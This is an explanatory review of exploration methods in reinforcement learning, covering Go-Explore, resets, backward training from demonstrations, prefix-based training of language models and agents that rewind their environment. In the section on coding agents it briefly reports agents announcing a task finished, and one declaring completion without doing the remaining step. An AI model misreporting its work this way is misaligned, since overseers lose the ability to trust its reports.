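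These results took 30 billion frames on most games, or about 16 years of continuous play. Ten exploration runs each supplied a trajectory after 2 billion frames, and training the policy took another 10 billion. (Pitfall's exploration score in the table comes from runs of 5 billion frames, because the search was still slightly below the human average after 2 billion.) RND used about 2 billion frames and Agent57 used 100 billion. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that many of the older methods had stopped improving, so more frames would not have helped them much.

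The frame count also excludes the play needed to return to each cell, because the agent resets to it directly. Without resets, the same amount of exploration would have taken far more frames.

The exploration phase alone found trajectories that beat the average human score on all 55 games in a standard collection. These scores are weaker evidence than those of the trained policies, because a memorised sequence of moves can score well in a deterministic game. The researchers did not train policies for the other 44 games, because doing so would have taken too much computation and existing methods already played those games adequately.

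### The robot-arm experiment

Go-Explore differed in many ways from the methods it beat on Atari. An experiment with a simulated robot arm allowed a closer comparison between Go-Explore and a novelty bonus that used the same cells.

The robot has to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of which are behind latched doors. It earns a reward only when the object is on the target shelf. The program controls all nine joints independently, whereas roboticists often restrict an arm's movement to make grasping more likely. The cells record the gripper's position, whether it is touching or grasping the object, whether the object is on the target shelf, and the positions of any door and latch.

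Ecoffet and colleagues ran two controls. PPO with no exploration method found no reward in 20 runs of a billion frames each. PPO with a bonus of 1/√*n* for each cell found none in 40 runs of 2 billion frames each, and discovered only a fraction of the cells that Go-Explore did. Go-Explore's exploration phase found successful trajectories for every shelf within 20 million frames. The robot acts 12.5 times a second, so 20 million frames is about 18 days of robot time, compared with five years for each run with the bonus.

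In 198 of 200 runs, training on these trajectories produced a policy that succeeded more than 98.5% of the time. The other two runs had still not succeeded after 3 billion frames.

Visit counts from 20 of the runs with the bonus suggest why they failed. In all 20, the robot touched the object and grasped it with both sides of the gripper at least once. But in 18, it grasped the object at most a tenth as often as it touched it, even though the bonus is highest for cells with few visits. In one of the other two, it never lifted the object, and in the other, it lifted the object less than a tenth as often as it grasped it.

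The robot had therefore found the stepping stone and had an incentive to return to it, but couldn't do so reliably. This is consistent with derailment, although a policy might also fail because grasping is hard to learn. Go-Explore could restore a state in which the robot was already holding the object, which the control could not do. The archive with resets did far better than the bonus, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the resets.

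### The simulator objection

PPO, RND and most other methods in these comparisons started every game from the beginning. In *Quick Opinions on Go-Explore*, Irpan (2018) accepted detachment as a sound diagnosis but objected to the claim that Go-Explore had solved Montezuma's Revenge. Go-Explore's search relied on a deterministic game or on resets, and its backward algorithm also needs resets. Irpan cites research on simulated robots in which starting from a wider range of states improved results more than almost any change of algorithm.

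Part of the dispute is about the purpose of testing methods on games like Montezuma's Revenge. Researchers deliberately withhold information about these games because they want methods that also work in environments where such information doesn't exist. A method that depends on resets may win such a game and still be useless in those environments.

Irpan also argues that a deterministic search can find solutions that no reliable policy can imitate. In one example, an archer can aim at a tiny bullseye worth 100 points or a wide one worth 50. Without wind, the tiny one is always the better choice. Suppose that in a strong wind the archer hits the tiny bullseye 10% of the time and the wide one 80%. Aiming at the tiny one now earns an average of 10 points per arrow, and aiming at the wide one earns 40, but the stored trajectory is still a shot at the tiny one.

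Ecoffet and colleagues describe a similar problem with a robot that has to cross a busy highway and has a safe overpass some distance away. With resets, the search can cross directly by saving its progress after each lucky step, and this shorter trajectory then replaces the one that uses the overpass. Suppose the crossing takes ten steps and the robot survives each with a probability of one half. An archive that always continues from the furthest point gets across in about 20 attempted steps, but a policy that faces new traffic every time survives only about one crossing in a thousand.

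In an update to their announcement, Lehman and colleagues replied that randomness in testing and in training are separate requirements. A rescue robot has to cope with the unexpected, but its users don't care whether it learned in a deterministic simulator. They expected most reinforcement learning to take place in simulators, because current methods need enormous amounts of experience and can behave dangerously while they learn. They proposed one benchmark that requires randomness only in testing and another that requires it in both training and testing, and acknowledged that they had not yet tested Go-Explore on the second.

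That reply is convincing where a good simulator exists. Irpan doubted that robotics would often have one, because physics simulators may not be fully deterministic and policies trained in them often transfer badly to real robots.

### Testing with sticky actions

The first published results had a simpler weakness. They came from test games that began with a random pause but had no sticky actions, and they were compared with RND scores from games with sticky actions.

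On Pitfall, policies that had averaged over 21,000 points with the help of hand-chosen features dropped to 4,655 when Lehman and colleagues tested them with sticky actions. When the researchers also added sticky actions to the robustification phase, the average recovered to 20,527. On Montezuma's Revenge without game-specific knowledge, training with sticky actions gave 33,836 points, close to the 35,410 of the original test. The 2021 results use sticky actions throughout robustification and testing.

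These tests address the concern that the final policy only repeats a memorised sequence, but not the objection to resets, because the exploration phase still searched a deterministic game and reset it directly to stored states.

### Learning to return without resets

*Policy-based Go-Explore* addresses that objection by training a goal-conditioned policy to return to the selected cell. It needs neither resets nor a deterministic game, and Ecoffet and colleagues trained it with sticky actions from the start. Because it learns a policy as it explores, it also needs no robustification phase.

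Such a policy has difficulty reaching a distant goal, and early tests that gave it only the final cell went badly. The algorithm instead gives it the next cell on the stored trajectory as its goal, then the one after that. The policy earns 1 point for each intermediate cell it reaches and 3 for the last. It doesn't have to follow the trajectory exactly, because reaching any of the nine cells after its current goal also counts. The algorithm adds extra randomness to the policy's actions only when the policy takes longer to reach the next cell than the stored trajectory did, and increases it gradually until the policy gets unstuck.

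Once the agent arrives, it either takes random actions or uses the policy to head for other cells, some of which may be new, with equal probability. Using the policy led to over four times as many discoveries as taking random actions. The advantage grew during training because a policy that has learned to get past one kind of obstacle can often get past similar ones, whereas an agent acting randomly has to get past each one from scratch.

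When told to go to the highest-scoring cell in its archive, the agent averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge after 12 billion frames and 20,093 on Pitfall after 10 billion. Another team independently developed a similar method, DTSIL, and trained it for 3.2 billion frames without sticky actions. After the same number of frames, policy-based Go-Explore scored about 18,000 points higher than DTSIL on Montezuma's Revenge and 6,000 higher on Pitfall.

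This is strong evidence that Go-Explore's success doesn't depend on resets alone. However, the agent's cells used hand-chosen features: its room and position in both games, plus the level and the keys it held in Montezuma's Revenge. These features can't explain the whole result, because a count-based bonus with the same features scored only 12,240 on Montezuma's Revenge. But Ecoffet and colleagues tested the learned return only with these features. The score of 43,791 depended on resets and the score of 97,728 on hand-chosen features, so these results don't show that Go-Explore can succeed with neither.

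Gallouédec and Dellandréa (2022) warn that Go-Explore can fail completely when its cells don't capture the right information. Their version, *Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore*, instead learns a compact description of each state and returns to states when few others have similar descriptions. It explored more than other leading methods in several difficult environments, including Montezuma's Revenge. These results measure only exploration, which doesn't guarantee a high score.

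Sticky actions are also a fairly mild form of randomness. A policy can usually correct a late jump, but it can't make crossing a busy highway safe. An agent that has to walk back to each cell is less likely to store a lucky crossing, because it would need to repeat the crossing in new traffic. It could also track how often it reaches each cell and avoid replacing a reliable route with a risky one. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed this safeguard but did not build it, since neither game needed it. They also did not try the learned return on the robot arm, where both phases used resets and the cells came from the simulator's internal data.

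### Restoring the state of a coding task

The objection to resets is much weaker when the solution has to work in the simulator itself. *Providing Rapid Design Feedback for 3D Obstacle Course Games* (2026) uses Go-Explore with resets to explore obstacle courses for their designers. The objection is also weaker for software, because a program can save the complete state of a virtual machine and restore it later.

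*Returning to Development States* (Graviet and Shah, 2026) tested this approach with coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands. The system saved snapshots of the whole machine as an agent worked and ranked them by signs of progress, such as edited files and test runs. If the agent failed, a new agent continued from a promising snapshot. The researchers compared this with starting again, on five command-line tasks with five runs each and a budget of a million tokens per run. Starting again allowed three fresh attempts, while the archive allowed one initial attempt and up to two continuations.

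Starting again solved 17 of the 25 runs, and the archive solved 6. On this evidence, resets that are exact and take little compute are not enough to make an archive worthwhile.

One reason is that the rewards weren't sparse. If every fresh attempt had the same chance of success, solving 17 of 25 runs with three attempts each would imply a success rate of about 32% per attempt. The researchers had chosen tasks of medium difficulty, so there was little need to preserve rare progress. An archive helps much more on tasks like the combination lock, where a fresh attempt almost never succeeds.

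Returning to a saved state also took extra work, because the new agent inherited the machine but not its predecessor's understanding of the task. It had to work out again how the project was organised and what remained to be done. In one case, a continuation used about 190,000 tokens, while a successful fresh attempt used about 90,000. Some agents ran out of budget before they could finish a repair. Others inherited a plausible but wrong solution and kept editing around it, whereas a fresh attempt would not have started from that mistake.

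Continuing from archived states rescued some failed attempts. In a follow-up test on a task called extract-elf, continuations succeeded after 67% of failed first attempts, while starting again succeeded 38% of the time overall. On another task, continuations succeeded after only 13% of failed first attempts. Returning to a state didn't always require a full snapshot. On extract-elf, restoring only the changed files or replaying the earlier commands led to success in all four runs.

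Graviet and Shah then built a task in which the important progress was stored in a database that the saved code changes did not include. They chose the snapshot themselves, so this tested only the value of restoring it. With 200,000 tokens left, agents that started from the full snapshot succeeded in 4 of 5 runs. Agents that started from scratch or from the saved code changes never succeeded. In the one failure with a snapshot, the database was intact, but the agent declared the task complete without doing the remaining step.

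In the main experiment, the system had to choose the snapshots itself, and it often picked poor ones. Early versions ranked states highly when the agent had only installed a package or announced that it had finished.

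## Starting from intermediate states

An agent can restart from states found in an archive, a recorded game, a textbook solution or the log of an earlier training run. Starting from any of these shortens the sequence of correct actions that the agent has to find by chance. It also lets the agent practice late parts of the task that it would otherwise rarely reach.

### Restart distributions

In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) analysed the advantage of starting from intermediate states using a *restart distribution*, which gives each state a fixed probability of being the agent's starting state. They contrasted this with "irreversible" experience, in which the agent follows a single trajectory and can never go back to try again from the same state.

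One example is a row of *n* states with the goal at the right-hand end. Two of the three actions move the agent left and one moves it right. From the left-hand end, an agent that acts at random needs 3(2ⁿ − *n* − 1) steps on average to reach the goal, or about 3 × 10¹⁵ steps for 50 states. Until then, a policy-gradient method has no reward to learn from. If attempts start at random places along the row, some start next to the goal and earn a reward almost at once.

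Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, looks for a policy that would do better from the states the agent visits after a restart, then shifts the current policy a small way towards it. It stops when the average improvement still available falls below some small number ε. The number of updates this takes doesn't depend on the number of states. The quality of the final policy π, compared with the best policy π\*, depends on the restart distribution:

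$$\eta(\pi^*)-\eta(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s\frac{d^*(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

Here η is the average reward from the task's normal start, γ is the discount factor, *d*\*(*s*) is the share of time the best policy spends in state *s*, and μ(*s*) is the probability of restarting there. The guarantee is weak if the best policy often visits a state where the agent rarely restarts.

On the 20-step combination lock, ignoring discounting, the best policy spends a twentieth of its time at each step. If attempts start evenly across the steps, the ratio is 1 everywhere. If they all start at the first step, μ is zero for the other 19 and the bound guarantees nothing. Spreading the starts very widely also weakens the bound. If the 20 useful states were among a million and the agent restarted in each of the million equally often, the ratio would be 50,000. Kakade and Langford therefore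 suggest using prior knowledge of the states that a good policy visits, which a demonstration provides.

Training from other states doesn't change which policy is best, since an optimal policy is optimal from every state. However, a neural network of limited size may be unable to represent that policy, and the network that does best on average from the restart states may not be the one that does best from the real start.

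### Resetting to states already seen

Kakade and Langford assume that someone supplies the restart distribution. Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024), in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that may reset only to states it has already encountered. The agent uses resets during training, but its final policy must work without them.

Their main result needs two assumptions. The first is that the functions the agent can choose from to estimate values include the correct one. The other, *coverability*, limits how different the experiences of different policies can be. It requires a single mixture of states and actions that covers what any policy would visit, to within a factor *C*. The number of attempts needed to come within ε of the best policy then grows, apart from logarithmic factors, no faster than

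$$\frac{H^5\,C^2\log|\mathcal{Q}|}{\varepsilon^4}$$

where *H* is the length of the task and |𝒬| is the number of candidate value functions. The raw number of states doesn't appear.

This makes *exogenous block* problems, a difficult class, tractable. For example, a robot might cross a room while a television plays in the background. The robot's actions affect only its position, but the camera image also depends on the television programme, which changes independently of the robot. If there are ten positions and four actions, *C* is at most 40, however many images the television can produce. Mhammedi and colleagues also assume that each image reveals the position and that the agent's candidate methods for inferring position from images include the correct one. Earlier algorithms needed further restrictions, such as deterministic movement.

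Resets help because they let the agent repeat an experiment. If an action leads to a worse result than the agent predicted, the prediction may be wrong, or the agent may have had bad luck. In an ordinary run, the agent may never see exactly the same state again, so it has only one outcome to judge by. With resets, it can take the same action from the same state many times and average the results.

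The algorithm behind the theorem is impractical because it has to search the whole set of value functions for the most optimistic one that fits the data. Mhammedi and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm, RVFS, which stores a small set of informative states and returns to them whenever its value estimates fail a test. RVFS needs a stricter form of coverability and stronger assumptions about the value functions, such as that the best action in every state is better than the others by a clear margin. They conjecture, but have not proved, that no algorithm could learn efficiently without resets under the two assumptions of the main result.

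### The backward algorithm

In Montezuma's Revenge, random actions earn a reward only about once in half a million steps. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, got around this by resetting the game to states from one recorded game. Their backward algorithm works as follows:

1. Start the agent a few moments before the end of the demonstration.
2. Train it by ordinary reinforcement learning until at least 20% of its attempts match or beat the demonstrator's score from that point on.
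3. Move the starting point slightly earlier and repeat, until the agent starts at the beginning of the game.

At first the agent starts in front of the key and needs a single jump to reach it. Later it starts halfway up the ladder to the key, then on the near side of the skull. Each new start adds only a short stretch that the agent hasn't learned. The agent doesn't copy the demonstrator's actions, so it can find better ones.

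On the combination lock, an agent trained this way starts at step 20, finds the right button, then starts at step 19, and so on. If it guesses at each new step until it succeeds and remembers the buttons that worked, it needs 40 attempts and 230 presses on average, compared with 2.1 million presses for random play from the start. The number of presses grows with the square of the lock's length, because the agent must replay the later steps each time it learns an earlier one. Salimans and Chen measured this quadratic growth on a similar toy problem, where training time from the normal start grew exponentially.

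Salimans and Chen's demonstration scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes of play. They are novices at the game and recorded the demonstration with a tool that let them rewind the game to correct mistakes. The trained agent scored 74,500. It collected more diamonds than they did and exploited a key that reappears after a while, a feature they hadn't known about. Training took about 50 billion frames and two weeks on 128 graphics processors.

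The agent was fragile. With sticky actions, its average score fell to 10,000. When it took a random action 1% of the time, it averaged 8,400. A random pause at the start of the game did little harm. The method also needed careful tuning, especially of the entropy bonus. Salimans and Chen found no settings that worked for the whole of Gravitar or Pitfall, and training took too much compute for them to check whether a second run on Montezuma's Revenge would succeed.

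Much of this fragility came from the training conditions and the single demonstration. When Ecoffet and colleagues used the same algorithm with ten trajectories and sticky actions, their policies beat the average human on all three games.

Moving the starting point back gradually appears to matter as much as resetting to demonstration states. Human checkpoint replay, an earlier Atari method, also began games from demonstration states but didn't work backwards through them. Salimans and Chen got no benefit from demonstration states without a gradual schedule. For Montezuma's Revenge, a schedule fixed in advance wasn't enough, and the starting point had to move according to the agent's success rate.

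### Starting a language model from a partial solution

A language model solving a maths problem can be reset without a simulator, because its state is the text so far. A trainer can put the first part of a solution into the prompt and let the model continue. The length of this *prefix* controls the difficulty. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) reports that the success rate rises almost steadily with prefix length, from nearly zero without a prefix to nearly 100% with a long enough one.

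Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It solves the problem unaided once in 1,024 attempts, and a group of 16 attempts contains a success less than 2% of the time. If the prefix supplies the first seven steps, the model succeeds on one attempt in eight and 88% of groups contain a success, so GRPO can learn from most groups instead of almost none.

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, took their prefixes from solutions written by people. They selected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed in all 128 attempts, and for each one looked for the shortest prefix from which the model could succeed at least once. They trained the model on equal numbers of problems with and without prefixes. The prefix was part of the prompt, so the model was never trained to reproduce it.

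The table gives success rates after training. All the tests were without prefixes, and the hard problems are the ones used in training.

| Training | Hard problems, 1 attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | HMMT 2025, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard problems, with prefixes | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
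| Imitating the full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% | 24.5% |
| Hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| The same, with prefixes for the hard ones | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

When the model trained only on the hard problems, prefixes raised its success rate on them only slightly. Ordinary training alone raised that rate from 0.6% to 13.6%, so the problems were easier to learn than 128 straight failures suggest. Prefixes helped much more when the training set, like real ones, also included easy problems (1,000 in this case). Without prefixes, the easy problems held back learning on the hard ones, and the model solved only 2.2% of the hard problems, compared with 14.0% with prefixes.

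Qu and colleagues attribute the damage to *ray interference*, in which reinforcement learning tends to keep improving where it already earns rewards at the expense of everything else. Kakade and Langford had described a similar problem in an example with two states. As the policy improved in the state it visited most, its share of time in the other fell from 20% to one part in ten million, leaving it almost no experience to learn from there. Entropy bonuses and rewards for pass@*k* didn't make more of the hard problems solvable.

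Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Reuse your FLOPs* that the model can supply its own prefixes. They chose 1,000 problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for long reasoning had failed 512 times in a row. They kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each problem, then took three prefixes from each solution, ending between 40% and 80% of the way through. Their method, PrefixRL, trains on these 3,000 prefixed problems and the 1,000 originals.

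With PrefixRL, final accuracy on the training problems was 45 percentage points higher than with the best alternative, which was to imitate the stored solutions and then use ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy was measured without prefixes. PrefixRL also needed about half as much computation to reach the same accuracy, including the computation used to find the solutions. For Qwen3-4B, the accuracy gain was 30 points. On new problems, the Llama model's success rate with one attempt rose from 38.2% to 61.3% on AIME 2025 and from 29.2% to 49.4% on HMMT 2025. Prefixes written by the Qwen model worked about as well for Llama as Llama's own.

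Setlur and colleagues also prove that adding prefixed problems doesn't change the goal of training. If every stored solution is correct and the network can represent a policy that reproduces them all, any policy that does best on the combined set also does best on the original problems. On some tasks, ordinary training needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the solution, while a learner that masters the longest prefixes first needs only a polynomial number, as with the backward algorithm. But Qu and colleagues caution that language-model training may violate the assumptions behind such theory, including the assumption that one policy can reproduce all the stored solutions. The theory also leaves out interference between problems.

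Other methods differ in how they use the help. *KnowRL* (2026) contrasts fixed-length prefixes with adaptive ones, and both with abstract hints that name a principle or strategy but give no steps. It also lists a work by Liao and colleagues in which the model writes its own hints from a known solution.

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) addresses partly wrong reference solutions. In its controlled simulation, every hard problem requires four difficult decisions, and the reference is always wrong about three of the eight kinds of decision. The method learns from a guided answer only if the answer is correct and improves on the unguided attempts. An average of 7.4 such answers per run was enough to reach 99.5% accuracy on new hard problems. So few were enough because the simulated problems share the same kinds of decision, which real problems do only to some degree.

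### Does the skill carry over to an unaided start?

A model that can finish a solution from an intermediate state may not have learned to begin one. The backward algorithm addresses this by gradually moving the starting point back to the beginning of the task. In the language-model experiments, much of the skill transferred to solving problems from the beginning without such a schedule.

Setlur and colleagues tested this by training only on problems with prefixes. Accuracy first improved at about the prefix lengths used in training, then at shorter ones, and eventually with no prefix. When every training prefix was very long, accuracy on problems without a prefix took much longer to improve, but the gain was measurable after 800 training steps. A neural network can improve this way because it uses the same parameters for all states, whereas an agent that stored a separate entry for each state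 would learn nothing about states it never visited.

The model also did more than memorise the prefixes. On one problem, over half the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first the model used it in about 90% of its answers. During training it gradually shifted to an approach based on a theorem of Dirichlet, which it had initially tried less than 2% of the time. Its answers to the problem without a prefix changed in the same way.

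A skill carries over better when the practised part is closely related to the rest. In another test, the researchers put one hard problem and its full solution in the prompt and trained the model to solve a second. When the same strategy solved both, the model's success rate within four attempts reached 63% on the second problem and 60% on the first, which it had never been trained to solve. Training on the first problem alone raised the success rate on that problem to only 18%. Pairs of unrelated problems brought no such gain.

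Qu and colleagues suggest that training with prefixes helps on unaided attempts because models trained for long reasoning often go back to check or redo earlier steps. When a model does this after a prefix, it also practises from points near the beginning of the problem. On an unaided attempt, it then has to reach only one of those points, from which it already knows how to finish. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to anything in the prefix. It solved more problems with prefixes than before but fewer without them, as the explanation predicts. They add that earlier researchers, whose models gave short answers, had to adjust the prefix length during training, possibly because such models rarely go back.

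*Off-Context GRPO* (2026) tries to remove the mismatch between training with prefixes and testing without them. It uses prefixes to generate attempts but computes the update as if the model had seen only the original problem, which directly trains the model to solve the problem unaided. A correction factor must account for the difference between the two prompts, and it can vary widely when the model would almost never have written such an answer without the prefix. Setlur and colleagues found training with a related correction unstable.

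The gains on AIME and HMMT show that these models didn't just memorise the training solutions. There is weaker evidence that models learn something entirely new from prefixes. PrefixRL used solutions that the base model had found itself after enough attempts, so its results don't show that training can reach solutions the base model could never sample. Human-written prefixes can introduce ideas that the model wouldn't have had, but Qu and colleagues expect that these won't be enough when a model lacks the knowledge a problem requires.

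### Branching from uncertain points

A trainer without any reference solution can still restart the model from the middle of its own attempts. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (Zheng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) adapts Go-Explore's separation of returning from exploring to language models. The model writes a solution, and the algorithm finds the tokens where the model's entropy was highest, meaning it was least sure how to continue. The algorithm then restarts the model just before each of these tokens and samples several new endings.

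The share of continuations from a point that end in a correct answer estimates that point's value. If the share rises from 25% at one point to 50% at the next, the text between them probably helped. If it falls from 25% to zero, the model probably made a mistake between them.

Zheng and colleagues set the strength of updates by multiplying the usual weight by e^(−Δ*V*), where Δ*V* is the change in value. A rise from 25% to 50% gives a factor of 0.78, and a fall from 25% to zero gives 1.28. Updates are therefore weaker where the model is already making progress, which is meant to preserve variety, and stronger where it gets stuck.

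In tests on competition maths, training was more stable and the model produced more groups in which every answer was correct. But the method discards any problem on which all the initial attempts fail, so it only makes better use of successes the model can already reach. Starting the model from a prefix of a known solution can produce the first success on such a problem.

### Agents that rewind their environment

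In the methods described so far, the training program chooses the starting state, and the model can't reset once training ends. An agent could also keep the ability to reset after training and choose when to use it. In *Travel Back to Move Forward*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents a rewind action that restores an earlier state of the environment. They tested it on text versions of the logic game MineSweeper, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, household tasks in ALFWorld and simple experiments in ScienceWorld.

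Their system, ReTRAIL, trains the agent to use this action. When the agent judges that it isn't making progress, it picks an earlier state and writes a short reflection on what it learned from the branch it is abandoning. The environment then returns to the earlier state, but the agent keeps the reflection. Graviet and Shah's coding agents had no such record when they continued from a saved state.

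Training uses two signals. One compares different continuations from the same restored state, much as GRPO compares answers to the same problem. The other rewards a reflection according to how much more progress the agent makes after rewinding than it made on the abandoned branch. If the abandoned branch completed two subgoals from the restored state and the new one completes five, the reward is 3.

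The table shows the success rates of Qwen3-4B trained with ordinary GRPO and with ReTRAIL. In every setting, the agent had at most 60 model calls, including those used for reflections.

| Environment | GRPO, no rewind | GRPO, rewind allowed | ReTRAIL, no rewind | ReTRAIL, rewind allowed | ReTRAIL, up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper | 54.6% | 51.6% | 58.8% | 63.5% | 95.3% |
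| Sokoban | 70.3% | 68.9% | 76.6% | 87.5% | 93.7% |
| ALFWorld | 91.3% | 90.8% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.5% |
| ScienceWorld | 48.9% | 47.5% | 56.7% | 62.0% | 71.2% |

When Ye and colleagues added the rewind action to agents that hadn't trained with it, GRPO did slightly worse in all four environments, and the other methods they tested gained little or also got worse. One likely reason is that exploring a branch and abandoning it uses up calls, so an agent that rewinds at the wrong moment has fewer left to finish the task.

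Hua, Yue and Ren (2026), in *Learning to Explore*, found something similar with agents that operate Android phones. When they told trained agents to try alternative actions in unfamiliar states, without training them to do so, scores fell in 8 of 12 combinations of model and training method. Their method, which trains agents to explore only when the information is likely to help, did better than existing methods in all four test environments.

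ReTRAIL's rise to 95.3% on MineSweeper needs careful reading because the three-attempt rule lets the agent continue after a fatal mistake. After hitting a mine, it can rewind and avoid that square, and a reflection can record what the mistake revealed about the board. Extra attempts also help other agents, but less. LaMer, a method that trains agents to learn across repeated attempts, rose from 57.2% to 70.8%. When Ye and colleagues replaced ReTRAIL's reflections with the raw text of the abandoned branch, its three-attempt score dropped from 95.3% to 69.7%, so most of its advantage depended on summarising what went wrong.

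Training with rewinds did little to improve ReTRAIL's play without them. Without rewinding, ReTRAIL scored 58.8% on MineSweeper, compared with 58.5% for the best other method, and was 2.3 points behind the best method on Sokoban. ReTRAIL is mainly useful where the agent can still rewind after training, whereas PrefixRL uses resets to train a policy that no longer needs them.

### Actions that cannot be undone

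Ye and colleagues warn that restoring a benchmark's state doesn't mean an agent could reverse the consequences of its actions in the real world. In Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner stays there because the player can't pull boxes. The program can free the box only by restoring an earlier copy of the whole game, and no program can restore a broken vase or make someone forget an email they have read.

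Actions that can't be undone become a bigger problem when an agent explores many branches. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of sending a harmful message on each branch it tries. After 100 branches, the chance that it has sent at least one is about 63%. In a simulator, resets would erase the messages from every branch except the one the agent finally chose, but real messages can't be erased this way.

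One partial substitute for a reset is for the agent to learn a model of its environment and explore inside the model. Mhammedi and colleagues point out that algorithms designed for resets then apply directly, because the agent can restore any state of its own model. The result is only as reliable as the model. For example, an agent that has never broken a vase may have a poor model of what breaks one.

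A policy that has learned to return to earlier states, like the one in policy-based Go-Explore, can reach them without a reset, but only if a route exists from its current state. A robot that has broken a plate, for example, can walk back to the kitchen but can't return to a state in which the plate is intact. Ecoffet and colleagues ended an attempt if the agent went too long without progress, partly because it might have reached a state from which no progress was possible. This still assumes that the agent can start over.

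People can sometimes restore the starting state by hand, for instance by putting a box back into a robot's gripper, but this limits the number of attempts. Agents that learn from recorded behaviour don't need to restore demonstration states. Salimans and Chen note that agents that imitate demonstrations usually need less control over the environment than their own agent did. The best imitation agents they list scored 29,384 and 41,098 on Montezuma's Revenge, well below their agent's 74,500 but far above what exploration bonuses had achieved by then.

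Where only a few actions are irreversible, an agent can explore freely and stop for approval before taking one of them. It can draft an email, rewind and redraft repeatedly, and a person can check the final version before it goes out. Ye and colleagues recommend safeguards of this kind, with human oversight for actions that may have serious or irreversible effects. These safeguards work only if the designers know in advance which actions are irreversible. An agent that has sent the wrong message can send a correction, but it can't return to the state before the recipient read the first one.

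## Deciding which states are promising

An archive needs a rule for grouping states into cells and a rule for choosing which cell to explore from. A poor grouping rule can put an important new state into a cell the archive already holds, so the search does not record it as new. If the rule for choosing cells is poor, the search records the state but rarely goes back to it.

### Cells made from shrunken frames

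When Go-Explore uses no game-specific knowledge, its cells are coarse greyscale copies of the screen. Ecoffet and colleagues make them by shrinking each 160-by-210-pixel frame and reducing the number of brightness levels.

Shrinking the frames too little gives nearly every frame its own cell. The archive then fills with states that differ only in trivial details, such as the position of a moving enemy, and the search needs too much time and memory. Shrinking them too much puts every frame in the same cell, so no state counts as new and exploration stops.

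The right settings vary between games, and they can change as the search reaches new parts of a game. The program therefore keeps a sample of up to 10,000 recent frames and regularly tries random values for the width, the height and the number of brightness levels. It adopts the values with the highest score on

$$O=\frac{H}{L},\qquad H=-\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\ln p_i,\qquad L=\sqrt{\left|\frac{n}{T}-1\right|+1}$$

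Here *n* is the number of cells that the sample falls into, *pᵢ* is the share of frames in cell *i*, and *T* is the target number of cells. *H* is the normalised entropy, which is 1 when every cell holds the same number of frames and falls towards 0 as the frames concentrate in one cell. *L* is 1 when *n* equals *T* and grows as *n* moves away from *T* in either direction.

The table works this out for a sample of 1,000 frames and a target of 100 cells.

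| How the frames fall into cells | *H* | *L* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cells with 10 frames each | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 cells with 500 frames each | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 cells with 1 frame each | 1 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| 100 cells, one of which holds 901 frames | 0.17 | 1 | 0.17 |

The last row has exactly the right number of cells, but nine-tenths of the frames fall into one of them, so the search would treat most of the game as a single place. The entropy term is meant to prevent this. The penalty for having too few cells is mild because *L* can't exceed √2 in that case.

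The score depends only on how the frames spread across cells, not on what they show. A setting can therefore score well and still merge two rooms that look alike, or lose a key that takes up only a few pixels.

### What hand-chosen features add

Ecoffet and colleagues also ran this search with the hand-chosen features of policy-based Go-Explore: the room and position, plus the level and keys in Montezuma's Revenge. They divided positions into blocks of 8 by 16 pixels. Small hand-written programs read these features from the screen, so the search didn't need access to the game's memory.

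With these cells, Go-Explore found all 255 rooms of Pitfall and reached the end of the third level of Montezuma's Revenge. The trained policies averaged 102,571 points on Pitfall, where the maximum is 112,000, and 1,731,645 on Montezuma's Revenge, where the human world record was 1.2 million. With cells based on shrunken frames, the averages had been 6,954 and 43,791. Only the usual time limit of 400,000 frames kept the score on Montezuma's Revenge from going higher. Without it, one agent often passed 40 million points, after the equivalent of 58 hours of play.

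A few features made this much difference because they let the search ignore everything else. The part of the Pitfall screen that the player can reach measures 160 by 160 pixels, or 200 blocks, so the whole game has at most 51,000 cells. The positions of the rolling logs and the time left no longer affect whether a place counts as new. A search can cover 51,000 cells many times over, but it could never cover every image the game can display.

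Leaving out a feature that matters can make the search discard its best states. Go-Explore keeps the higher-scoring state in each cell, so in Montezuma's Revenge, an archive that ignored keys would replace a state where the player has saved a key for the end of the level with one where the player has just used it for points. Recording the keys puts these states in separate cells, so the archive keeps both.

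The effect of the grouping is easier to isolate on Pitfall, where the gain was roughly fifteenfold. The gain on Montezuma's Revenge was about fortyfold, but there the researchers also used the features to choose between cells.

### Learning the grouping

Someone who has played Montezuma's Revenge can quickly list its important features, but nobody can do this for an environment they don't yet understand, which is where exploration is most useful. Ecoffet and colleagues suggested that a program could learn the cells, or replace them with a continuous measure of how densely the search has covered each region.

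Gallouédec and Dellandréa's Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore takes the second approach, learning its descriptions of states. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Intelligent Go-Explore*, object that the description needs periodic retraining and that the method could easily miss rare discoveries. The second objection is plausible because the network learns from states the agent has already visited. A state seen only once contributes almost nothing to training, so the network may describe it in the same way as thousands of ordinary states.

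A learned description can replace the designer's knowledge of what the screen contains, but it doesn't show which differences matter for the task. For example, picking up a key may change as many pixels as a torch flickering, even if only the key matters for the task.

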